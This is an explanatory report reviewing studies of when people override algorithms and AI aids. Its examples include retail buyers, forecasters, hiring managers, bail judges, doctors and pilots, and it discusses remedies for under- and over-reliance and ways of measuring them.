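*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes a 12-month randomised experiment on more than 30,000 products at an American car-parts retailer. A software tool picked out products that sold too poorly in a particular store to justify their shelf space, but the company's buyers could decide to keep them. The buyers rejected more than half of the tool's choices, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). For each product, the retailer followed the buyer's decision in about 85 per cent of the stores and the tool's in the rest.

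The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. This figure covers only the products in the experiment, all of which the tool had recommended removing.

For products new to the market, however, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23 per cent. The tool predicted demand from sales histories, car registrations and the weather, but new parts have no sales history. Buyers could also draw on what manufacturers knew about which parts fail. Manufacturers learn this early because owners of cars under warranty get parts from dealers, who buy them from the manufacturer. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers exchange such information all the time.

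The overrides produced an overall loss because most of the products were older. On average, an override of a new product gained about three times as much as an override of an older one lost. Accepting all the buyers' overrides would therefore have produced a net gain if more than about a quarter of the products had been new.

The same two researchers and a colleague got the opposite overall result from a second experiment, at a spare-parts chain. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that profit was 4.92 per cent higher when merchants could override the algorithm's forecasts than when the company relied on automation alone. The merchants changed the demand forecast and let the algorithm work out the stock, whereas the buyers in the first experiment reversed the tool's decision. That may explain the different results, but the tools and products may also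 have differed.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix covers 24 merchants and 17,476 products, and ranks the products by the gross margin they had earned the year before. The top tenth accounted for about two thirds of the net gain from overriding. The top three tenths accounted for 107 per cent of it, because overrides of the other products lost money on balance. The company could have earned slightly more by letting the merchants review only those top three tenths.

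FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes another study in which managers improved stocking decisions, this time for parts with volatile demand. The odds that managers would override the model were only 5.71 per cent higher for these parts. A manager who overrode half of the recommendations for parts with steady demand would override about 51 per cent of those for parts with volatile demand, so managers barely focused their overrides on the cases where they could help.

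### Adjusted sales forecasts

Companies that forecast demand by computer usually let staff adjust the figures. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products, all based in Britain. On average, staff adjusted 75 per cent of the forecasts. At the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points.

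Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments outside the retailer went in the wrong direction, as when someone raises a forecast from 600 units to 650 and the company sells 580. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. If the three companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points. But a ban would have been impractical, since a planned promotion is a good reason to expect higher sales.

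*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that small adjustments achieved little and often made forecasts worse. People tend to make large adjustments only when they have good information, because they risk embarrassment if the change turns out badly. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that forecasters made many of the small adjustments merely to show that they were still doing their job.

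An adjustment can make a forecast worse even when the person making it knows something useful. Kesavan and colleagues show why by splitting its effect on the variance of the forecast's errors into two parts:

change in error variance = variance of the adjustments + 2 × covariance of the adjustments with the computer's errors

The first part is always positive, because people's adjustments vary, which adds noise. The second is negative if people tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Suppose the computer's errors are typically 50 units and a manager's adjustments are typically 20. The adjustments reduce the variance only if their correlation with the errors is more negative than −0.2. If the adjustments are typically 50 units, the correlation must be more negative than −0.5. The merchants' adjustments at the spare-parts chain did reduce the variance, adding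 about 2,360 and removing about 4,130.

At the retailer in Fildes and Goodwin's study, forecasters' upward adjustments raised the average error from 32 to 65 per cent. This comparison with the untouched forecast made their judgement look worse than it was, because they were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, not the most likely level of sales. Such estimates should usually be higher than actual sales. The comparison did reveal, however, that the retailer had never defined what its "forecasts" were meant to predict.

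Newer evidence is less favourable to adjusting algorithmic forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half the products. Forecasters showed little sign of making good use of information the algorithm lacked, and seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

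### Managers and hiring tests

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and encouraged but did not require managers to use it. People hired after the test was introduced stayed about a quarter longer. This was a considerable benefit because new workers spent their first weeks in paid training, and half of those whose jobs had ended had left within 99 days.

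Hoffman and colleagues then looked at how often each of 445 managers hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Managers who did this more often hired people who left sooner. A rate of exceptions one standard deviation higher went with jobs that were 6 to 7 per cent shorter, or about a week on a 99-day job. If managers had made exceptions only when they had useful information that the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people.

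The study did not assign applicants to managers at random, so the cause is less certain than in the retail experiments. The records also show only who started work, not who received an offer, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this error is less likely.

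They also followed applicants whom a manager first passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12 per cent longer than the reds. Greens stayed only 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Among workers whose output the firms measured, they found no evidence that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people to offset the shorter stays.

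The results suggest that many exceptions were mistakes, but not that managers should never make exceptions. These managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from a bad choice. A manager who hires for a complex job and then works with the recruit every day may know more about what a test can't measure.

### Bail judges and a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city. When these judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, the law allows them to consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scores this risk and recommends release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent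 overall.

A judge may override the algorithm because they want to release more or fewer people than it recommends, which is a difference in policy, not in skill at predicting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have occurred if the judge had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

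The judge will have detained some of those 80, and nobody knows what those defendants would have done if released. But the court's shift system gave judges similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. For each cut-off on the risk score, the researchers plotted every judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everybody below the cut-off. Without the shift system, they could only have assumed the best or the worst about the detained defendants, which would have put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere between 0 and 98 per cent.

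With it, their estimate is 90 per cent. When they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favourable to the judges about the remaining defendants, the figure was still at least 87 per cent. At the release rates the judges chose, their decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

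Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only arrests for violent crimes, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This suggests that the results don't simply reflect judges accepting more missed court dates in pursuit of some other goal, such as preventing violence.

The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar records. Experience, sex, race, political party and having a law degree did not predict which judges did better, but former police officers were less likely to.

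The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, although that case provided almost no information about those defendants.

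Public pressure changed how often judges followed the algorithm without making their decisions more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same researchers found that judges facing a contested election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to following the recommendations about as often as before.

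### Doctors and AI

Doctors are harder to study in this way, because hospitals seldom assign patients at random and the right diagnosis may never become known. Researchers can instead compare doctors' decisions with guidelines based on clinical trials. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jason Abaluck and others that did this for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In that study, measurable differences in how much patients would benefit from treatment did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and many doctors did no better than chance. But Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. They may know when a guideline doesn't fit, or they may be as overconfident about their own treatment as about anyone else's.

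In experiments, researchers can settle the correct diagnosis in advance. In 2023 Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions did not, on average, make the radiologists more likely to decide correctly unless they also had the clinical history. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to the radiologist alone or the AI alone.

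Experienced radiologists seem particularly likely to reject good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which they tended to ignore correct AI advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. In another study it cites, radiologists in two of three departments stopped using the AI's findings because reconciling them with their own was so demanding.

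Wolczynski and colleagues found a similar decline in an experiment on personal finance. People who considered themselves experts accepted less advice as they made more decisions, even though all of it was appropriate. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so seeing the AI fail can't explain the decline.

The first well-known trial of doctors with a large language model also found little benefit. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected correct answers, but others may never have obtained them, because the doctors chose what to ask, while the researchers gave the model each complete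 case with a carefully written prompt.

Later trials were more encouraging. In 2025 Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on how to manage patients' treatment. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by about 6.5 points, to roughly the level of the model alone. That year, Robert Korom and colleagues also reported on nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI system that checked their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. They made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without it. The study does not show whether they would have done better still by accepting more of the warnings.

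In a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its AI system diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard simulated cases correctly, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians. These figures give an idea of how much overrides could reduce accuracy, although the study did not measure overrides. If a physician with 36 per cent accuracy replaced the AI's diagnosis with their own in a random fifth of such cases, the share of correct diagnoses would fall from 83 to about 74 per cent. The drop would be smaller if the physician could recognise the AI's errors, and also in routine cases that both usually get right.

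Doctors can also follow an AI too readily. Vinas, Blanco and Matute reported in *PLOS Digital Health* in 2026 that physicians kept following an AI's incorrect classifications.

### When people add to a system

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in 2024. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to use the AI's answer. The combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content, such as text.

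These experiments date from 2023 or earlier. AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, so the average result of combining people with AI might well be worse on a similar set of tasks today.

The car-parts buyers did worse than the tool overall but better on new products. An organisation can therefore gain by comparing people with the system on each type of case it can recognise beforehand, and allowing overrides only where people do better. It should check the result on cases not used in the comparison, because if old records are divided into enough groups, overrides will have turned out well in a few of them by chance.

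It is harder to decide which people should keep the power to override. The bail judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so their success was not just luck. But most of the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to base that decision on.

### Putting a price on overrides

The net cost of overriding is:

harmful overrides × loss from each − corrective overrides × gain from each + cost of the operators' time

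In the bail study, judges override the algorithm in about 2,000 of roughly 11,000 cases a year. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year. They put the saving at $2.8 million, or roughly $9,300 per case, using the lowest available cost for each type of offence.

The net figure of 300 is the number of cases of misconduct that overrides cause minus the number they prevent. Suppose 500 overrides each cause one case, 200 each prevent one, and the other 1,300 make no difference. Suppose also that each override takes ten minutes of a judge's time, at $150 an hour.

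| | Number a year | Value of each | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful overrides | 500 | $9,300 | +$4.65 million |
| Corrective overrides | 200 | $9,300 | −$1.86 million |
| Judges' time | 333 hours | $150 | +$0.05 million |
| **Net cost** | | | **$2.84 million** |

That comes to about $1,400 per override. If training prevented half of the harmful overrides and none of the corrective ones, the net cost would fall to about $0.5 million, so allowing overrides would still be worse than following the algorithm every time. Allowing them would become worthwhile only if harmful overrides fell below about 195 a year.

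The cost of overrides also depends on how the court would use better predictions. The table assumes that it would detain as many people as before, so the cost of jailing them cancels out, but it could instead release more people. The misconduct rate was 15.9 per cent among the defendants whom the judges released, and would be an estimated 14.7 per cent if the judges released everyone. Angelova and colleagues calculate that releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year and recover $58 million in earnings and government benefits, about twenty times the saving in the first calculation. The number of misconduct cases would still rise, from about 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants, because more people would be free. At $9,300 each, the extra cases would cost about $1.5 million a year.

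When losses vary widely, an organisation should add up the actual losses rather than multiply the number of overrides by an average loss. At the spare-parts chain, a few overrides on high-earning products mattered more than thousands of others. A hospital should measure harm to patients separately from what it might pay in a lawsuit.

Operators' time was a trivial part of the cost in the bail example, but it matters more when each decision is worth little. The drug company in Fildes and Goodwin's study spent about 80 person-hours a month on 17 meetings to review forecasts. At £50 an hour, that is £48,000 a year, including the time spent on forecasts people left unchanged. To be worth making, the adjustments would have to reduce stock costs and lost sales by at least that much.

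## How to reduce under-reliance without causing over-reliance

The remedy depends on why operators override. If an autopilot takes too long to engage, designers should make it quicker, and if most alarms are false, they should change the threshold or grade the alarms. Neither change requires operators to think differently about the automation. Other remedies suit operators who misjudge how good the automation is, want more say in the result, have lost trust after a failure or can't respond in time.

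Any of these remedies can lead to over-reliance. If operators simply agree with a system more often, they make fewer harmful overrides but also correct fewer of the system's errors. This is largely what happened when used-car buyers saw the fullest display.

### Feedback and training

The simplest remedy for an appraisal error is to tell operators how many mistakes they and the aid each made on the same cases, but this often isn't enough. In an experiment that Hall Beck, Mary Dzindolet and Linda Pierce published in 2007, 55 per cent of people still refused a better aid after this feedback. When the researchers combined the feedback with scenario training, 29 per cent refused.

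The feedback targeted appraisal errors, and the scenario training targeted intent errors, in which people know the aid is better but still rely on themselves. Suppose the aid is right in 85 cases out of 100 and each operator in 75. If 55 per cent of operators refuse the aid, the group gets 79.5 per cent of cases right. If 29 per cent refuse, it gets 82.1 per cent right. The training recovers almost half of the accuracy lost to refusals, but an organisation that stopped there would still get about three fewer decisions right in every hundred than if everyone used the aid.

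How people respond to feedback about an aid's performance depends on whether they have seen it make mistakes. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, reported three studies in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers with an aid's help. Telling students how well the aid had done led them to rely on a better aid if they had not seen its individual errors. Students who had seen its errors distrusted even a reliable aid. In the earlier experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, students had seen the aid's answer after every photograph, which may explain why most kept to their own decisions despite the feedback.

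Employers should let operators see a system's errors, because operators need to know where it fails and will find out eventually anyway. But employers can choose what operators see first. A trainer might begin with how many errors the operator and the system each made, then go through both sets of errors on the same cases, so that the operator can compare the system's mistakes with their own.

In the 2003 studies, explaining why the aid sometimes errs also restored people's trust in it. But the explanation made people rely more on the aid whether or not that reliance was warranted. People who know that software can mistake a shadow for a soldier find a false detection less alarming, but they still don't know how often the software is wrong. An explanation of errors therefore needs to include the error rate.

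Training people to look for an AI's faults can worsen under-reliance. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), participants practised debugging an AI system. The researchers hoped this would teach them when to rely on it, but participants relied on it less afterwards, possibly because the exercise showed them its weaknesses early. Across the whole study, participants were right 64 per cent of the time with advice from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time, and on average they thought they could do better than it.

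That last belief is about the participants themselves, so more information about the AI might not correct it. The evidence on correcting self-confidence directly is mixed. He and colleagues' tutorial hardly changed how often people took the advice, but the methods of Sieck and Arkes and of Ma and colleagues worked better. Low self-confidence can make people follow a bad system, so training should aim to make people's self-estimates accurate, not just lower.

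### Information about when the system is reliable

An operator who knows that a system is right 80 per cent of the time still has to decide whether to believe it in each case. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues tested whether more specific information helps in *Beyond Predictions* (2025). They asked 272 people to use details such as age, job and education to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Everyone except a control group received advice from an AI that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. All participants learned the correct answer after each decision.

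One group saw only the AI's answer. A second also knew that it was right 80 per cent of the time. A third saw how confident the AI was in each answer, and a fourth saw how often it had been right about similar people. The researchers produced that last figure by training a second, simpler model to group cases by where the AI tended to go wrong.

The table compares how readily people followed the advice. A figure of 2 means the odds of following it were twice as high as in the group that saw only the answer.

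| What people saw | Correct decisions | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice marked as reliable | Odds of following wrong advice marked as doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Answer and AI's confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

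Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made them somewhat more likely to agree with it. The estimated increase was about the same for right and wrong advice, although the increase for wrong advice could be due to chance. Both kinds of case-by-case information had a larger effect. People followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice that came with a warning, and they scored slightly above the 80 per cent they would have got by always agreeing.

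*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing doctors how an AI performed on similar past patients, based on Behzad and colleagues' study of 272 participants. The article says that stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions, that information about similar cases did, and that this information helped most when the AI was wrong but confident. The study's results support the first two claims, but ordinary confidence scores worked at least as well as information about similar cases. Both displays made people more likely to follow wrong advice that was marked as reliable. The increase was smaller with similar cases, but that difference could be due to chance.

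Behzad and colleagues tested members of the public guessing incomes, so their study is only indirect evidence about doctors. They also chose the AI's eight errors so that four came with misleadingly high confidence figures. Showing the system's confidence might help a hospital more if the system is rarely both confident and wrong, and might do harm if it is often overconfident.

Written explanations seem riskier. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people visual puzzles that they solved only 24.6 per cent of the time alone. With an AI's answer they solved between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, and no additional information produced a statistically detectable improvement on that. The kinds of information did differ in which errors they went with:

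| What accompanied the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Its estimated probability of being right | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| An explanation written by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |

Taken at face value, these results show that the explanations gained 8.4 points when the AI was right and lost 21.3 points when it was wrong. They would therefore be the better choice only if the AI were right more than about 72 per cent of the time. Someone who measured only how often people accept good advice would prefer the explanations however often the AI was wrong.

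### Letting people adjust the output

People who reject a system because they want some control may accept it if they can change its output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* tested this with forecasts of high-school students' scores on a maths test. Participants learned that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose between its forecasts and their own. Only 32 per cent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

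Once people could adjust the model, how much they could adjust it hardly affected whether they chose it. In a second study of 816 people, 47 per cent chose the model when it was fixed, 68 per cent when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles, and 71 per cent when they could adjust them by up to 10. People with the 10-percentile limit moved the forecasts by 5 on average, so most didn't use all the control they had.

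A third study looked at the accuracy given up. After a first round of forecasts, participants chose a method for a second round, with these results:

| Method chosen | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, with changes of up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

Careful people may have been more likely to choose certain methods, but the results were similar in the first round, when the researchers assigned methods at random. In that round, limited changes to the forecasts did no detectable harm, while people who could change them freely did worse than the unchanged model.

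Combining the second and third studies gives a rough estimate of the net benefit of letting people adjust a model. If 47 per cent of people use a fixed model and the rest make their own forecasts, the average error is about 21.5 percentiles. If 71 per cent use a model that they can adjust by up to 10 percentiles, the average error is about 19.8. If everyone used the model unchanged, it would be 18.2. Allowing adjustments therefore removes about half of the extra error that results when people refuse the model.

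Being able to adjust a model's forecasts may also make people more willing to use them unchanged later. In the third study, 30 per cent of those who could adjust the forecasts in the first round chose to use them unchanged in the second, compared with 12 per cent of those who couldn't. Part of the gap may exist because people who couldn't adjust the forecasts had made none themselves, and so had not seen how large their own errors were.

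Letting people adjust another person's forecasts raised acceptance from 21 to 41 per cent, about the same increase as for an algorithm's forecasts. This suggests that people want some control over a forecast whether it comes from a person or a machine.

The effect has held up fairly well. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. The share choosing the model rose from 51 to 74 per cent when participants could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles. Showing them graphs of how the model worked made no detectable difference (64 per cent chose it with the graphs and 60 per cent without). Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova partly confirmed the original finding in a 2023 paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*.

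Unlike the original, though, Bohlen and colleagues' study gives no support for limiting the changes:

| What participants could do with the model | Average error in bicycles |
|---|---|
| Accept it unchanged or reject it | 128 |
| Adjust it by up to 50 or reject it | 110 |
| Change it freely | 100 |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but a plausible reason is that everyone in the third group saw the model's predictions, while people in the first two groups who rejected the model never did. Seeing a prediction may prevent the worst guesses, even if people then adjust that prediction. All three groups still did worse than the model, whose average error was about 80.

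A tight limit has a more serious drawback where people have information that the model lacks. At the companies Fildes and Goodwin studied, large adjustments to sales forecasts were useful and small ones achieved little. A rule that permits only small changes would stop forecasters from adjusting fully for a planned promotion, while still allowing changes of little value. The limit is still worthwhile if it gets people to use a model they would otherwise reject, but forecasters should be able to make a larger change if they state the new information behind it.

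### Restoring trust after a failure

Operators who switch off a controller after a failure may never find out that it has been repaired. Before asking them to use it again, an engineer should make sure that it works. If a controller still failed in one run out of 20, the chance of 60 clean runs would be only about 5 per cent, so 60 clean runs are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is lower than one in 20.

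The operators then need to see the controller working. It can calculate the settings it would use while the operator stays in charge, and the display can show them next to the operator's own.

Parallel running can show whether a system or a person forecast sales more accurately, because both forecasts can be checked against actual sales later. It provides less evidence about a pump controller, because the display shows only what the controller would have done, not how the plant would have responded. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from a simulator or from letting the controller run the plant.

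Showing people more of a system's output can even make them trust it less. In *Effect of Shared Information on Trust and Reliance*, Gao and Lee had 24 engineering students forecast demand using two statistical models, which they could consult only one at a time. Half the students also saw the forecast from the model another user had supposedly chosen. Because students picked the better model about two thirds of the time, the extra forecast often came from the worse one. Those who saw the extra forecast gave less weight to the forecast they had selected, most of all early on when demand was changing sharply, and said afterwards that the bad forecasts had made them cautious.

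Both groups were about 86 per cent accurate, but would have reached 95 per cent if they had always chosen the right model and followed it completely. A display of parallel output should therefore include a running score for the system and the operator, because people can give a few conspicuous misses more weight than a good record that nobody has added up.

The controller can then return in stages. It might first give recommendations, then act after the operator confirms, and finally act alone, starting with products that cost little if spoiled. Each stage should have a test for moving to the next, such as making fewer errors than the operators over 100 runs. Without such a test, a cautious manager could prolong the disuse by keeping the system in the first stage indefinitely.

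**Explanations when trust is low.** In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tried changing an AI's behaviour according to how much its user trusted it. Members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases, with advice from a simulated AI. After each of 30 problems, they learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of the AI's correct diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 40 per cent at other times.

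In one version, the AI gave a short argument for its answer only when the user's trust was 4 or lower. This reduced under-reliance at those moments by 13 to 31 per cent, depending on the task, and made final decisions more accurate. Giving the argument every time helped less and made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate overall. Showing arguments against the AI's answer only when trust was above 8 reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 per cent, and the two measures worked well together.

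Pretending that the AI was thinking harder, by showing the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, did not help people with low trust, so it was no substitute for giving them an argument.

The method is promising because it reduced one kind of error without increasing the other by as much. But it is hard to use at work, because Srinivasan and Thomason had to ask people after every decision how much they trusted the system, and could not estimate trust well from behaviour alone. The results for medicine need repeating because there were only 20 doctors in each condition.

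Researchers have also tested whether a machine can repair trust by what it says after a mistake. In 2015 Paul Robinette and colleagues had 319 people take part in a simulated office evacuation, where they could follow a robot that had already guided them badly once. An apology or a promise to do better did not work immediately after the mistake, but it did when the robot gave it as people were deciding whether to follow again. In 2023 Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot that kept making mistakes. None of them fully restored people's view of its trustworthiness, and denials did worst.

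An apology from an automated system gives users no evidence that the fault is gone. If it restores their trust in a system that nobody has repaired, they go from justified distrust to over-reliance. A message shown when users are deciding whether to rely on the system would be more useful if it described the repair and the results since then, for example "sensor replaced on Monday, 60 test runs without a fault".

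### Making overrides harder

An organisation can let operators override the system but require them to give a reason. This catches careless overrides and creates the record needed to tell later whether an override rested on information the system lacked.

In a trial published in 2016 by Daniella Meeker and colleagues, requiring doctors to give a written reason reduced unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions. When doctors in some practices prescribed an antibiotic for an illness it doesn't help, the software prompted them for a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. Over 18 months, the rate of such prescriptions fell from 23.2 to 5.2 per cent in these practices and from 24.1 to 13.1 per cent in the comparison practices, so the requirement itself accounts for about 7 percentage points of the drop.

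The doctors knew that colleagues could read what they wrote. If operators instead choose from a menu of reasons that nobody reads, one in a hurry can pick the first item every time. Requiring a reason also slows down good overrides. In the hospital that Nanji and colleagues studied, almost every override of a duplicate-drug alert was appropriate, so asking for reasons for those overrides would waste doctors' time, but asking for them when doctors override kidney-function alerts might prevent harm.

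A second opinion is more expensive but can separate good overrides from bad. Take again the inspector who is right about 75 per cent of welds and overrides an aid that is right about 90 per cent. They disagree about 300 welds in 1,000. If other inspectors of the same ability judge those welds without knowing either answer, and the override stands only when all the inspectors agree, the results are:

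| Inspectors who must agree | Harmful overrides | Corrective overrides | Correct decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 225 | 75 | 750 |
| Two | 56 | 56 | 900 |
| Three | 14 | 42 | 928 |

Two inspectors only match the aid alone, and they require 300 extra inspections. Adding a third requires 112 more, and the team then outperforms the aid. These results depend on the inspectors making independent errors. If the same poor radiograph misleads everyone, or the second inspector defers to the first, the review adds much less.

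The strictest option is to block the override. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested this with an alert that warned doctors against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. Doctors who met a near-complete block dropped the order 57 per cent of the time, compared with 13.5 per cent in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, a harm that compliance rates alone would not have shown.

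### Systems that act by themselves

Some operators can't respond in time, however much they trust the system. A fighter pilot who has blacked out in a hard turn can't obey a warning to pull up. In 2014, the US Air Force therefore began equipping its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

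In 2016, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness over Arizona. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

The designers put avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing collisions. The system waits to take over until almost the last moment, when an alert pilot would normally have already pulled up, so it seldom interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose. Because it acts so late, it may fail to prevent some crashes, but pilots would have a reason to switch off a system that often took over needlessly. Pilots can still override it.

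Airliners have a similar option for TCAS. With the standard equipment, pilots disconnect the autopilot and fly a climb or descent command by hand. In 2009, Airbus introduced a mode on the A380 in which the autopilot flies the command unless the pilot disconnects it. This addresses slow and weak responses, which were common in the European radar data, and pilots pulling the wrong way in surprise.

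Even partial adoption would help. If half of all aircraft flew the commands automatically and without fail, the share of encounters in which both aircraft comply would rise from about 14 to about 48 per cent, again assuming crews respond independently.

Removing the operator's discretion is easiest to defend when the operator has no time to check the system or may be incapacitated, and when the system has a record of being right much more often than the people who override it. The consequences of a mistaken action by the system matter just as much. An unnecessary automatic pull-up lasts a few seconds and takes the aircraft away from the ground. The automatic trim on the Lion Air 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor, and the crew that survived did so by switching it off.

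A system that acts on its own should check its sensors against each other, limit how much it can change and have a cut-off that operators have practised using. Pilots can also do little to intervene if they have never been told that the system exists or what it feels like when it acts.

These conditions rarely hold in offices and hospitals, where people usually have time to look at the evidence. The car-parts retailer would have increased its profits by removing its buyers' discretion altogether, but it would have lost the gains they made on new products. It would also have lost a source of information, because designers can learn from corrective overrides where the system goes wrong.

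### Checking whether the remedy worked

To tell whether a remedy worked, an organisation needs to measure how often operators override right advice and how often they override wrong advice, before and after the change, on cases with known outcomes. A fall in the overall override rate is not enough to show that it worked. The table shows two possible results for the weld inspector who at first ignored the aid.

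| | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | Correct per 1,000 if the aid is right 90% of the time | Correct per 1,000 if the aid is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 25% | 75% | 750 | 750 |
| After, inspector agrees more | 10% | 30% | 840 | 720 |
| After, inspector discriminates better | 10% | 60% | 870 | 810 |

The total override rate falls from 30 per cent to 12 or 15 per cent, so you can't use it to tell the two outcomes apart. Accuracy rises in both, but an inspector who has only learned to agree with the aid stays more accurate than before only while the aid is right more than 75 per cent of the time. If a new supplier's steel or a worn detector lowers the aid's accuracy to 70 per cent, the inspector will be less accurate than before the remedy.

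Operators' response to wrong advice is hard to measure because a good system rarely gives it. In a review of 200 cases, an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time will be wrong in about 20, and an override rate estimated from those 20 will typically be off by about ten percentage points. Reviewers can collect more cases by searching past records for the aid's errors and mixing them into ordinary work or training, without telling operators which they are. They should report the override rates for correct and wrong advice separately, since the mixture will contain far more errors than normal work does.

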